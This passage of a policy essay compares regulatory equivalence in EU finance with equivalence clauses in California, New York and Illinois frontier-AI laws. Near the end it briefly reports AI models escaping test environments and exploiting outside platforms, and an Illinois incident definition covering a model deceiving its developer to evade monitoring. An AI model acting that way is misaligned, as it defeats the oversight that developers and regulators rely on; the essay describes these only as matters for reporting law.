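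The Commission set a limit because it doesn't want the EU to depend so heavily on outside clearing houses. A working group concluded in 2021 that building up clearing in the EU would take several kinds of reform, and the Commission judged that June 2022 was too soon for them. New legislation requires the EU firms concerned to hold active accounts at EU clearing houses and, since June 2025, to clear a certain number of trades through them. The three-year extension gives the Commission time to see whether this works.

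PostTrade 360 reports that the securities industry wanted no time limit, while the European Parliament's economic committee warned that another extension could weaken efforts to move business to the EU. The committee's worry is reasonable, because firms have seen the Commission extend two deadlines and may well expect it to extend the third. The duty to use EU accounts will probably do more than the expiry date to reduce the dependence. The date won't put much pressure on anyone unless enough business moves for the Commission to be able to let recognition lapse in 2028 without causing a crisis.

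### Checking 26 banking regimes by questionnaire

EU law requires the Commission to update its list of equivalent bank regimes at least every five years, with help from the European Banking Authority. A first round of monitoring in 2021 covered only a few countries. In 2024 and 2025 the authority sent all 26 jurisdictions on the list a questionnaire about material changes since their recognition. The authority then considered how far each jurisdiction had adopted the Basel standards and whether the results were similar to the EU's.

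The EBA acknowledges the limits of this method. It relied mainly on the foreign authorities' own assessments, supplemented by public sources and its own data. It did not independently verify foreign supervision or visit any of the countries, and the questionnaire did not expressly cover money laundering or the handling of failing banks. The EBA sent the results to the EU institutions in a confidential report, with detailed analysis only of the jurisdictions that replied.

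A questionnaire is a decent way to learn about new laws, since a regulator has little reason to hide a published text. It is much worse at detecting weaker enforcement, because a supervisor that has lost a third of its inspectors may not tell a foreign authority that could withdraw recognition. Confidentiality may encourage franker answers, but it also prevents outsiders from challenging them. The EU's insurance authority went beyond a questionnaire with Bermuda and carried out an on-site assessment.

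An AI authority would have far fewer regimes to watch, so it could visit them. It could also retest some of the models that B's institute had passed, although a few clean results would prove little. If A retested five models and found no dangerous fault that the institute had missed, the institute could still be missing such faults in up to 45 percent of models, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With 20 clean retests, the upper limit would fall to 14 percent, but B might not release that many frontier models in several years. A should therefore keep reading the institute's files on the models that passed.

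### When a firm breaks its home rules

A regime can work well even if one of its firms breaks the rules. Under substituted compliance, a swap dealer in Frankfurt that breaks a European capital rule also fails to meet the American requirement that the rule stands in for. The CFTC said in 2020 that it could bring a case against such a dealer, and it kept its power to examine foreign dealers. In their *Request for Guidance Concerning Substituted Compliance* (IIB, ISDA and SIFMA, 2025), three trade associations asked when it would bring such a case. They also recalled an earlier complaint that the CFTC lacks the expertise to interpret foreign law.

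CFTC staff answered on 20 May 2025, less than eight weeks later. According to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Releases Procedures On Registered Non-U.S. Swap Entities Using Substituted Compliance* (2025), the foreign regulator interprets and applies the home rules. If staff suspect a material breach, they first consult that regulator. A&O Shearman's *CFTC Releases Guidance On Registered Non-U.S. Swap Entities Using Substituted Compliance* (2025) sets out what happens next:

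- If the foreign regulator decides that the firm complied, CFTC staff close the inquiry.
- If it finds a breach, staff wait while it considers what to do, and normally drop the matter if it is satisfied with the remedy.
- If it hasn't decided, staff wait. If it says that it won't decide, staff treat the firm as compliant and close the inquiry.

Staff can still recommend a case in "exigent or extraordinary circumstances", such as a threat to American financial stability or losses to American customers that the CFTC could recover. The two law firms' summaries of the procedure differ on when this exception applies. A&O Shearman mentions it only for cases where the foreign regulator has found a breach and accepted a remedy. Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC Staff Publishes Enforcement Referrals Procedure* (2025) also applies it while the foreign regulator is still deciding, which matters if that regulator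 is slow.

A separate staff letter from April 2025 explains what counts as material. Staff consider harm to customers or markets, the firm's size, prolonged failures of its controls, deliberate misconduct by managers, and lack of progress in fixing known problems. They raise smaller problems directly with the firm. The CFTC's *New Division of Enforcement Policy on Cooperation* (2026) has since replaced older staff policies on self-reporting, but it doesn't mention the 2025 procedure, so that procedure still seems to be in force.

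Letting the home regulator go first makes sense because it knows its own law and a firm is less likely to face two contradictory readings of the same rule. But treating a firm as compliant because its regulator won't decide is too generous. A regulator that is short of staff or wants to protect a national champion could end an American inquiry by doing nothing. The CFTC should at least count such a refusal as evidence when it next considers whether foreign supervision is still comparable.

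The procedure would need two changes before an AI authority could use it. First, A could let B's institute interpret B's law but set a deadline, perhaps two weeks, after which A would decide for itself. Second, A should keep the power to stop a dangerous model at once and consult B afterwards, because A may not be able to recall the model later.

### Five credit-rating findings repealed

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. The European Commission recognised the rules of nine jurisdictions for these agencies, including Australia's in 2012. The EU tightened its rules in 2013 and applied the new requirements to foreign regimes from June 2018.

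The European Commission found in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/1276* (2019) that Australian law still met all the original conditions but fell short of the new EU requirements in five of the seven areas it compared. The two satisfactory areas were the treatment of rating outlooks and the protection of confidential information. Among the gaps, Australian law did not stop a rating agency from rating a company that owned more than 10 percent of the agency. Agencies had to notify a company before publishing its rating only when this was "feasible and appropriate", and the law set no minimum time for a reply.

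In July 2019 the Commission repealed its equivalence findings for Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore, and renewed those for Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico and the United States. It had warned the affected countries and let them respond, but some decided that the volume of business didn't justify new legislation. Bloomberg's *EU to Strip Five Countries of Some Market Access Rights, FT Says* described this as the first time the EU had withdrawn such rights, although the EU had let Switzerland's temporary recognition lapse a month earlier.

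The repeals seem to have had very little effect. A&O Shearman names only Mexico, the United States and Japan as countries whose agencies had obtained the certification that an equivalence finding makes possible. Foreign ratings could also be used in the EU through endorsement, in which an agency in the EU vouches for them. In Rahmat Lim's *Ratings issued by credit rating agencies in Singapore* (2019), the Singaporean regulator says that Singapore's agencies already used endorsement and would continue to do so.

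Valdis Dombrovskis, a vice-president of the Commission, called the decision "some kind of a precedent for monitoring adherence", according to MercoPress (2019). It is a good precedent for the procedure, since the Commission took technical advice, gave notice and published its reasons. But it gives little evidence of whether the Commission would withdraw a finding that European firms badly needed, and the British extensions suggest that it would hesitate.

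### How long a finding should last

Short recognition terms force the assessing authority to collect fresh evidence. They also give it leverage, because the foreign country has to earn each renewal. If a regime deteriorates at a random moment between reviews, the authority will find out after half the interval on average, which is two and a half years with five-yearly reviews and six months with annual ones. Five years is far too long for AI, since the compute needed for a given capability may fall tenfold in about two years or less.

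Firms prefer long recognition terms because they have to plan. Insurance Europe (2023), the European insurers' association, argued that failing to renew provisional equivalence would put EU insurers at a serious competitive disadvantage abroad. An AI developer that starts work on a model 18 months before release would want to know whether tests done at home will still be accepted abroad. Frequent renewals also burden the authority. The CFTC took 33 months to assess European capital rules, so it could hardly repeat the full assessment every year.

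An authority can avoid much of this conflict by reviewing a finding several times before it expires. A might recognise B's institute for four years but review its work every six months, and immediately after events such as the dismissal of its director, a large budget cut or a serious incident with a model the institute had passed. A would decide on renewal at least a year before the recognition expired. Firms would have a reasonable period for planning, and A would still get fresh evidence and could suspend the finding if it had to.

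A threat of suspension only works if A can withstand the disruption, and much of the disruption from an abrupt withdrawal falls on A's own side. European banks would have to move their London positions quickly, and companies in A might suddenly lose the models from B that their products are built on. Foreign governments know this, so they may not take a threat of withdrawal very seriously. The authority also has a reason to overlook bad news, because acknowledging it could oblige it to cause disruption that A can't withstand. A legal duty to act, like California's duty to revoke recognition of a federal AI standard that no longer qualifies, limits that temptation but doesn't reduce the disruption.

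A can plan ahead to make withdrawal less disruptive. The European Commission can phase in the withdrawal of all or part of a decision, and A could likewise apply a withdrawal to new models first while its own evaluators check the older ones. A should keep those evaluators operating even while it relies on B, just as endorsement remained available for credit ratings. It could also borrow from the clearing rules and require hospitals, banks and power companies that use B's models to keep a tested alternative. They would need one anyway, because a court can end a finding at short notice, as the EU Court of Justice might with the American data finding.

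### Signs of weak monitoring

Delay after a known failure is perhaps the easiest sign to spot. ESMA reported the gaps in Australian credit-rating law in November 2017, and the new requirements applied to foreign regimes from June 2018, but the equivalence finding stayed in force for more than 14 months after that. The delay probably did no harm because nobody was using the market, but a similar delay in withdrawing recognition from an AI institute could last through several generations of models.

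Another warning sign is a renewal that takes little account of a change already under way. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Decision (EU) …/… of 17.9.2025* (2025) extended Japan's provisional status for ten years just as Japan was replacing its method of calculating insurers' capital. The decision mentions the new method in a sentence but mostly describes the old thresholds. The Commission can review the finding at any time, but it set no date for checking how the new method works in practice.

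Outsiders should also be able to tell which findings are in force. A 2015 decision gave Australia, Canada and the United States provisional status for their insurance rules, but only until 1 January 2026. The later renewals don't cover Australia or Canada. EIOPA's list includes the September 2025 renewals but shows only the 2015 decision for these two countries, so an insurer can't tell from it whether their status has ended.

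A long record without changes is harder to judge, because the foreign regime may simply have stayed sound. If A has monitored B's institute properly for four years, it should be able to produce questions it asked, files it read, visits it made and at least a few disagreements with the institute's staff. A has been relying on B's word if all it has is the institute's annual letter confirming that nothing has changed.

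## How equivalence decisions become political

The European Commission decides which countries to assess, how strictly to judge them, how long a finding lasts and whether to renew it. It can base each choice on the foreign country's rules and supervision, or use the choice to get something else from that country's government. The same decision often fits both explanations:

| Choice | A sound reason | A political use |
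|---|---|---|
| Whom to assess first | Many domestic firms would benefit | Rewarding an ally or keeping a rival waiting |
| How strict to be | A failure in that country would do more harm at home | Demanding more from a government that resists other requests |
| When a finding expires | The foreign regime is new or about to change | Setting a date that falls during unrelated negotiations |
| Whether to withdraw | Rules or supervision have got worse | Punishing a government in another dispute |

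The order in which countries are assessed probably gets the least attention, because a country that is still waiting has no decision to complain about. It may not know what it could ask for. For *Cross-Border ‘Data Adequacy’ Frameworks under GATS Article VII*, Saluste (2025) interviewed European Commission officials about adequacy decisions on personal data. They said the Commission can combine several legal tools when a country's own laws don't protect data well enough, as it did for the United States. But the Commission has discussed this option only with countries already in adequacy talks, so others may wrongly assume they have no chance of an adequacy decision.

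### The Swiss stock exchange

The clearest political use of equivalence in EU finance concerned shares in Swiss companies such as Nestlé and Novartis, which investors could trade in Zurich and on EU exchanges. The EU's share trading obligation required EU investment firms to trade such shares either in the EU or on a foreign exchange that the Commission had found equivalent. Without that finding, they would in principle have had to stop trading Swiss shares in Zurich. The Swiss exchange handled about 70 percent of trading in large Swiss companies' shares, according to an August article in the trade publication FOW (2019), so both sides had a lot of business to lose.

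In December 2017 the Commission recognised Swiss exchanges for one year, but recognised exchanges in Australia, Hong Kong and the United States without an expiry date. It treated Switzerland differently because the EU wanted the country to sign a general treaty on how it would keep up with changes in EU law and how the two sides would settle disputes. The treaty was mainly about areas such as air transport and the free movement of people, but, as Deslandes and colleagues show, the Commission wrote into its decision that an extension should depend in particular on "progress made towards the signature" of this treaty.

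Switzerland prepared a countermeasure in November 2018. According to SIF's *Measure to protect Swiss stock exchange infrastructure* (2025), a chronology from the Swiss finance ministry's international office, the measure would have no practical effect as long as EU recognition lasted. The Commission then extended recognition by six months and let it lapse on 30 June 2019. It explained that the Swiss had shown no intention of making further progress on the treaty, and did not claim that Swiss exchange rules had got worse.

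The next day Switzerland banned EU exchanges from offering trading in certain Swiss shares. This may look like a strange way to protect a stock exchange, but it worked because of how the EU had written its rule:

1. The EU rule applied to shares that investors regularly traded on EU exchanges.
2. Because of the Swiss ban, EU exchanges stopped trading Swiss shares.
3. The rule therefore no longer covered Swiss shares, and EU firms could keep trading them in Zurich.

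That July, FOW (2019) explained that investors could trade Nestlé in Zurich, New York or Singapore but not in Paris, London or Frankfurt. The plan depended on EU authorities accepting that trading of Swiss shares in the EU was no longer significant. They did, and by the exchange's own account nearly all trading in Swiss shares moved to Zurich. The EU's exchanges lost the business, but Deslandes and colleagues quote an early assessment by the Brussels think tank Bruegel that the Swiss exchange was neither worse nor better off.

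Switzerland broke off the treaty talks in May 2021, and in January 2024 it moved the countermeasure from an emergency ordinance into ordinary law. The EU later revised its trading rule, which made the Swiss ban unnecessary, and Switzerland lifted it for the EU on 1 May 2025. The Swiss government, the Federal Council (2025), said in its announcement that it would keep seeking recognition. By then the lapse had lasted almost six years and had produced neither a treaty nor an equivalence finding.

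SwissBanking's *Viability of Swiss stock exchange infrastructure protected* claimed that Switzerland had long met every requirement for unlimited recognition. A bankers' association has an obvious interest in saying this, but Britain's experience supports it. After leaving the EU, Britain kept a copy of the share trading rule, assessed the Swiss regime for itself and found it equivalent from 3 February 2021. Trading in Swiss shares then resumed in London. Britain wanted that business, so it wasn't a neutral judge either. Still, two authorities with almost the same law reached opposite results on the same exchange, and the Commission had twice found the Swiss rules good enough.

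### Britain after Brexit

Brexit may have influenced the Commission's handling of the Swiss case. FOW, a trade publication, suggested in August that the Commission feared setting a bad precedent for Brexit and wanted to finish the Swiss treaty before its own term ended that October. This is FOW's interpretation of the Commission's motives, but the timing makes it plausible.

Similar rules do not guarantee an equivalence finding. When Britain left the single market at the end of 2020, it had copied nearly all EU financial law into its own, yet it received very few of the available findings. The Commission recognised British clearing houses for a limited time, which it has since extended. It also gave a short-lived finding to the British depository that settled trades in Irish shares, but gave none for share trading in London.

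Some of the gaps had nothing to do with Britain. Deslandes and colleagues noted in 2019 that the Commission had never made a finding for investment services to professional clients or for alternative investment funds, so no country had access on that basis. The Commission also had a serious argument for caution. British ministers had said they wanted the freedom to change the rules, and the Commission wanted to know how far they would go. London was also far larger than any other foreign financial centre the EU dealt with, so a mistake would have done more damage.

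But the possibility of future changes is a reason to monitor a country and set an expiry date, as the Commission did for clearing. It recognised Britain where European banks couldn't quickly move their business and mostly withheld recognition where they could. This pattern is consistent with protecting financial stability, but also with trying to attract business from London. An AI authority should notice when its own findings follow the same pattern. If country A recognises B's testing only for models that A's companies can't replace, the decision probably reflects A's dependence on those models more than the quality of B's testing.

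### Stricter with some countries than others

The Commission treated American clearing houses more strictly than Singaporean ones. Proportionality, the idea that greater exposure justifies closer scrutiny, is a good defence of this difference, but its legal basis is less clear. *Equivalence as Emerging Principle of EU External Relations Law* points out that, among the EU laws it examines, only the one on markets in financial instruments provides for proportionality. The Commission made its clearing house decisions under a different law.

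This defence is harder to accept in data protection. More personal data flows from the EU to the United States than to almost any other country, so a proportionate assessment would be especially strict. Yet *Equivalence as Emerging Principle of EU External Relations Law* concludes that economic considerations led the Commission to accept American guarantees that were not always stringent. The EU Court of Justice annulled two of the Commission's three findings. The size of the American market apparently made the Commission stricter in one field but more lenient in data protection, and proportionality can explain only the strictness.

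The Commission's 2019 policy paper lets it consider sanctions, money laundering, tax and "other relevant external policy priorities". The last category could cover almost anything, including the Swiss treaty. Some of these criteria help an assessor judge the quality of supervision. For instance, a country that tolerates money laundering may have weak bank supervisors. A disagreement over tax policy is much less useful for judging whether a country's clearing houses are safe.

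Trust is a better reason to look beyond the rules. A supervisor that relies on a foreign counterpart needs honest answers in a crisis, and a hostile government could tell its officials to stop cooperating. The Commission accordingly counts a deterioration in "bilateral cooperation/mutual trust" among the developments it may respond to. An assessor should check whether a diplomatic dispute has affected cooperation between the supervisors. A quarrel about fishing rights isn't a good reason for A to reject the results of B's AI institute if the institute still answers A's questions and lets A's staff watch its tests. But A should react if the institute has started to withhold files, even if relations are otherwise excellent.

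### How politics weakens a finding

Political decisions also make equivalence findings less useful to everyone who relies on them. Suppose an authority assesses 100 foreign AI regimes, of which 30 are unsafe. These numbers are invented. If the authority considers only safety and makes no mistakes, it approves 70 and refuses 30. Now suppose that political disputes lead it to refuse a fifth of the safe regimes, and trade pressure leads it to approve half of the unsafe ones:

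| | Safety only | With politics |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 70 | 71 |
| Unsafe regimes among those approved | 0 | 15 (21%) |
| Refused | 30 | 29 |
| Safe regimes among those refused | 0 | 14 (48%) |

The totals hardly change, so counting approvals would not reveal the problem. But a positive finding has lost most of its value. A regime had a 30 percent chance of being unsafe before assessment, and approval now lowers that only to 21 percent. A refused regime is now only slightly more likely to be unsafe than safe.

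If the authority refuses a safe regime, firms repeat tests they could have skipped, but if it approves an unsafe one, dangerous models may reach its market. The Swiss case drew a lot of attention because a government and a stock exchange had reasons to complain. An overly generous finding pleases both governments and the firms concerned, so it may go unnoticed for much longer.

### Do safeguards help?

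Published criteria make political influence easier to see but don't prevent it. The Commission included the Swiss condition in the published text of its decision. In September 2018 the European Parliament voted 564 to 71 for a resolution, *Relationships between the EU and third countries concerning financial services regulation*, that called for a clear framework for granting and withdrawing equivalence and a yearly explanation of every decision. It also asked the Commission to make findings depend on foreign rules against tax avoidance and money laundering. The Parliament evidently wanted a more orderly process that could also serve aims beyond financial supervision.

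A yearly explanation would still help if the Commission separated its judgement of the foreign regime from its other reasons. In the Swiss case, it could have said that the exchange rules met the criteria but that it was withholding recognition because of the treaty. Switzerland would have been no better off, but investors and other regulators would have known that the rules were sound.

**Separate technical advice** lets outsiders compare the advice with the final decision, if they can read it. The Parliament wanted the EU's financial supervisory bodies to publish their monitoring results, but the 2019 reform of those bodies had them report to the Commission in confidence. The process is more open in data protection. Saluste notes that the Commission doesn't publish its internal assessments, but the European Data Protection Board publishes its opinion on each draft decision. The Commission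 can ignore the opinion, but anyone can see where it did and ask why.

An AI authority should follow the data protection model. Its technical staff could publish their conclusion before ministers decide, withholding only test details that would be dangerous to release. Ministers could still refuse recognition, but they would have to dispute that conclusion or openly give other reasons.

Courts have been much better at correcting generous findings than refusals. Max Schrems could challenge the Commission's findings on American data protection because EU law gives individuals a right to privacy. A foreign government has no comparable way to challenge the Commission's refusal or withdrawal of equivalence. A lapse is especially hard to contest, since the Commission only has to let a date pass. In AI, courts might not correct even generous findings unless legislatures gave someone the right to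 sue, for example domestic developers, consumer groups or people harmed by a model.

World trade rules appear to protect a country that an authority treats unfairly. Article VII of the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) lets a member recognise foreign standards by agreement or on its own, but not as a means of discriminating between countries. A member that recognises one country must also give others a chance to show that they deserve the same, and must notify the WTO.

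Governments have hardly used these rules for data. Saluste found that neither the EU nor any other WTO member had notified an adequacy decision. The only recognition involving personal data that Saluste could find in the WTO's records was a Swiss one on telecommunications. Without notification, other countries have less opportunity to ask for the same terms, and discrimination is harder to notice. No WTO tribunal has interpreted the main terms of Article VII, so nobody knows whether adequacy decisions comply with it.

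Article VII applies to the "authorization, licensing or certification" of service suppliers, and lawyers disagree about which decisions that covers. In earlier work that Saluste discusses, Mishra concluded that only the American data scheme qualified, because companies certify that they follow its principles. Saluste argues that every adequacy decision qualifies, since each authorises companies in the foreign country to receive data without further safeguards. By that argument, Article VII would probably also cover a finding that lets B's developers offer their models in A without another check.

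The Swiss treaty condition is hard to reconcile with the GATS exception for prudential measures in finance. But Switzerland chose a ban that took effect overnight rather than a trade case that could have taken years. Most countries don't have such a convenient countermeasure. In AI, an authority accused of discrimination could invoke the separate GATS exception for essential security interests, and that claim would be hard to dispute when the evidence is secret.

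### Trade pressure on EU digital rules in 2026

The Commission is also under pressure from outside. On 23 July 2026 it fined Google 890 million euros because the company used its search engine and app store to steer customers towards its own services. The next day, President Trump announced an investigation into EU fines on American technology companies. He predicted "a substantial TARIFF" on the EU and said that the penalties would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). American lawmakers had asked him for such an investigation earlier that week, according to *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

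The lawmakers wanted Trump to use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets a president impose tariffs on countries whose trade practices are unreasonable or discriminatory. The threat is credible. The day before Trump's announcement, the White House had used Section 301 to impose tariffs on imports from more than 60 countries over their enforcement of bans on goods made with forced labour. In November the US trade office, USTR (2026), found that 14 economies had burdened American commerce through excess manufacturing capacity. None of these cases concerned AI, and the July dispute was about the EU's rules for digital markets and online platforms.

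American critics make a similar complaint about the EU's AI Act. In *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, an article for a Washington think tank, Nagrath (2026) argues that the law falls mostly on American companies and weakens them against Chinese competitors. Fines for the most serious violations can reach 7 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, with lower maximums for less serious ones. For Microsoft, which had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, 7 percent would be about $19.7 billion, more than the $13 billion in yearly revenue that Nagrath gives for its AI business.

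Nagrath is right that American companies bear most of the costs, but this doesn't show that the EU discriminates against them. Regulating an industry usually costs the most in the country that dominates it, and American companies build most of the models above the law's compute threshold, which is the same for every developer.

An equivalence finding would be a tempting concession in a dispute like this. It costs the EU budget nothing, the Commission has wide discretion to grant it, and it would reduce regulatory obligations for the companies Washington wants to protect. If the Commission had been assessing American AI rules in July 2026, critics would have attributed a positive finding to the tariff threat, and Washington might have treated a negative one as another unfair trade practice.

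A negative finding could also look like an attack on the US president's policy. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts the EU's approach with an American one that leaves supervision to the companies. An authority that requires binding rules would have to find such a pact insufficient, however well the companies behaved. It should therefore announce this requirement before it assesses any country, so that no government can plausibly claim the requirement was invented to keep its companies out.

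### Why AI is more exposed

Nagrath cites an estimate that only 12 developers have probably trained models above the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk, of which seven are American and only one is European. American chatbots account for more than 95 percent of chatbot traffic in Europe, compared with 0.03 percent for Chinese ones. One equivalence finding for the United States would therefore cover most of the models that Europeans use, and refusing it could disrupt much of the market.

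Unequal treatment would be hard to prove in AI because so few countries host frontier developers. Researchers could question the Commission's strictness towards American clearing houses because Singapore had similar rules and got an easier assessment. If an AI authority assesses only the United States and China, it can attribute any difference in treatment to their laws and political systems. It could make the comparison fairer by applying the same list of test cases to both regimes and, most importantly, to its own.

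The rivalry between the United States and China also puts pressure on other countries. A smaller country might want to recognise both American and Chinese testing if both were good enough. But Washington could see recognition of Chinese testing as a political choice, and Beijing could see a refusal the same way. Commissioning the technical assessment jointly with several other countries would give the smaller country some protection, because neither power could easily blame it alone for the result.

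Secret evidence makes political decisions easier to hide. Anyone could read the Swiss exchange rules, and Britain was able to check them for itself. But an AI institute can't publish the details of a test showing that a model helps people make a biological weapon. If A rejects B's institute and refuses to explain why, outsiders can't tell whether A found a serious fault or wanted to protect its own developers. A could let a small group of experts from other countries examine the evidence in confidence and publish only whether they agree. This would be slow and some governments would refuse, but it would come close to the check Britain provided in the Swiss case.

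Security and trade interests overlap much more in AI than in share trading. Country A may have good reason to distrust a testing institute run by a military rival, since the institute could conceal a dangerous capability that the rival's army wants to use. But the same distrust would also serve A's trade interests by keeping the rival's companies out of its market. If A offers in trade negotiations to drop its objection in return for lower tariffs, the objection was probably never about security.

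## Equivalence clauses already written into AI law

Laws in California, New York and Illinois let frontier developers meet some state duties by following a federal standard. The EU's AI Act allows foreign bodies to test some AI systems for the European market. These clauses borrow much from finance and product safety, but none lets an authority accept a foreign country's rules for frontier developers.

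### How California's clause works

California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both duties are in section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces. Subdivisions (h) to (j) of that section explain how a federal standard can replace them:

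1. The Office may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document's standards for incident reporting must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to require any reports to California.
2. A developer that wants to use the federal document declares this to the Office.
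3. California then treats the developer as compliant with the section to the extent that it meets the federal standard. A developer that breaks the federal standard also breaks California law.
4. The arrangement ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or the Office revokes the designation. The Office must revoke it if the federal document no longer passes the test in step 1.

This closely resembles substituted compliance for swap dealers. But a developer has reason to be careful about making the declaration, because the federal deadline may be stricter than California's. Suppose the Office designates federal guidance that requires reports within 72 hours, and a developer that has declared its reliance on the guidance files a report on the tenth day. The developer has broken California law, even though the report would have met California's own deadline.

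California can designate non-binding guidance, whereas the European Commission's equivalence decisions in finance require binding rules. A developer's declaration that it will follow the guidance makes the guidance enforceable against that developer under state law, much as New Zealand's optional licence binds the benchmark administrators that take it.

One weakness of the clause is that the Office compares only the texts and doesn't have to check whether any federal agency enforces the standard. California can't easily enforce the standard itself, because neither the federal government nor the developer has to send it the reports. The Office might learn of a late or missing report only from a whistleblower, a member of the public or a helpful federal official. Its yearly summary of incidents, due from January 2027, could also leave out everything that developers reported only to the federal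 government.

Developers don't gain much either. On California's form, they report the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The clause doesn't affect duties in other sections, such as publishing a safety framework.

### New York and Illinois

New York's clause, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting*, is nearly identical to California's, but it also requires developers to send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it. Sending the copy takes developers almost no work and lets New York see what it has to enforce. California should add the same requirement.

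The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes much further. A federal measure must match the state's incident reporting, and it must also address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways and require equivalent independent audits. A developer that follows such a measure counts as compliant with the whole Act, to the extent that the developer meets the federal standard.

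| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Must the state designate a qualifying measure? | No | No | Yes |
| What the federal measure must match | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, risk mitigation and audits |
| What it can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Potentially the whole Act |
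| Copies of federal reports to the state | Not required | Required | Not required |
| If the measure falls short later | State must revoke | State must revoke | Agency must update its online guidance |
| Start date | Already in force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois is right to ask for more, because it has more to lose from a mistake. A federal measure could replace duties such as a published safety framework and a yearly outside audit, which large developers must have from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

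The clause is drafted less carefully than it was conceived. The Act also contains whistleblower duties and requires large developers to file a yearly disclosure statement, but the conditions for designation mention neither. Morrison Foerster sensibly reads the clause as covering incident reports, frameworks and audits, but the statute refers to compliance with "this Act" and doesn't list the duties a developer can replace.

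The Illinois clause is also unclear on how recognition ends. In California and New York, a developer loses its protection when the state revokes the designation. The Illinois text mentions only withdrawal by the developer. If a federal agency weakened its standard, the Illinois agency would have to update its website, but a developer could argue that it was still compliant until it chose to withdraw. A court might well reject this argument, since the clause refers to a "designated" measure. Still, an authority writing its own clause should state that protection ends when the designation does, perhaps after a short transition.

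### Would the same federal rule pass in all three states?

Suppose a federal rule required reports within seven days. California could accept it, because the state's own limit is fifteen days. New York and Illinois would probably refuse, because seven days is more than twice their limit. A developer using the federal rule in California would still have to file separate reports in the other two states.

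A federal deadline of 72 hours might not be enough either, because the clock could start later than it does under state law. In New York and Illinois, it starts no later than when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Suppose a developer reaches that point on 1 March and confirms the incident on 11 March. Its report is due in both states by 4 March. Under a federal rule that counted from confirmation, the report would be due on 14 March, ten days later. That would still meet California's 15-day deadline, which would fall on 16 March if the developer discovered the incident on 1 March.

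None of the clauses specifies whether a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. A federal rule might require reports within 24 hours but cover only cyberattacks. An official comparing deadlines would call it stricter, while one comparing which incidents reach the government would call it weaker. The second comparison is better, because a quick deadline doesn't help with incidents that nobody has to report.

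The three states also don't recognise one another's laws, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "substantially harmonized". A New York report would usually contain everything California requires and be filed well before California's deadline, but a developer can't use that report to meet California's reporting duty because New York's law isn't federal.

### Has any state designated a federal measure?

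There is no sign that any state has designated a federal measure. In May 2026, the California Office of Emergency Services' page on California's law, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, offered a reporting portal but listed no federal measure. In September, Morrison Foerster still described designation as something states would do in the future. The clauses in New York and Illinois haven't taken effect yet.

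The existing federal measures look like poor candidates for equivalence. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to models before release. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models for the federal government, has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Early access and testing may reduce risk, but neither is a standard for reporting incidents.

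A 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure is closer in form. But *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report. A definition written for cyberattacks would probably also miss some AI incidents. Illinois, for example, requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

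The easiest route would be for CAISI to publish guidance on incident reporting with a 72-hour deadline and definitions that match the states'. California and New York could designate it without action by Congress, but Illinois could do so only if the guidance also covered risk mitigation and audits.

Congress could pass a law that meets every condition in the clauses and still makes them unnecessary. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal framework, which Khan analyses, would require yearly independent audits like those in Illinois, but it would also preempt, or displace, the state laws. Developers wouldn't need a state's permission to follow the federal rules if the state's own rules no longer applied.

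Khan's main worry about this plan is that Congress could displace the state laws at once, while CAISI might need years to develop the evaluation methods that the federal regime depends on. In the meantime, neither regime would work properly. Designation avoids this problem because a state's rules stay in force until a federal standard is ready to replace them. I think this is the best argument for an equivalence clause over immediate preemption. The drawback is that state officials can delay or refuse a designation, and developers may have to satisfy several regimes while they wait.

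States have their own reason to include these clauses. A court can find that a federal law displaces state law even if the federal law doesn't say so. The law firm Morrison Foerster thinks the clauses make this less likely, because they give states a way to reduce conflicts with federal rules. The clauses wouldn't protect a state law that Congress expressly preempted.

### California may raise the bar

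A federal measure may soon have to meet a higher standard in California. In November 2026, the state published recommendations for stronger AI rules, including wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing, and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model (summarised in Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

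If the legislature expanded the reporting duties in section 22757.13, the test for federal measures would automatically become stricter, because the clause compares them with whatever that section requires. The Office would have to revoke the designation of any measure that no longer met the test, much as the European Commission repealed its finding on Australian credit ratings after EU rules changed. The clause would still not cover testing and shutdown duties unless lawmakers extended it.

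The announcement refers to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Under the Illinois definition, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so developers might not have to report many of these escapes. A federal standard could therefore be equivalent to a state's current rules and still fail to cover much of what now worries officials.

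The announcement also shows how politics could affect a designation. Governor Gavin Newsom accused the federal government of a "reckless failure" to create meaningful AI oversight, and his own Office of Emergency Services would make the decision. If the Office rejected a federal standard, federal officials could easily blame party politics.

### A bill that looks to Europe

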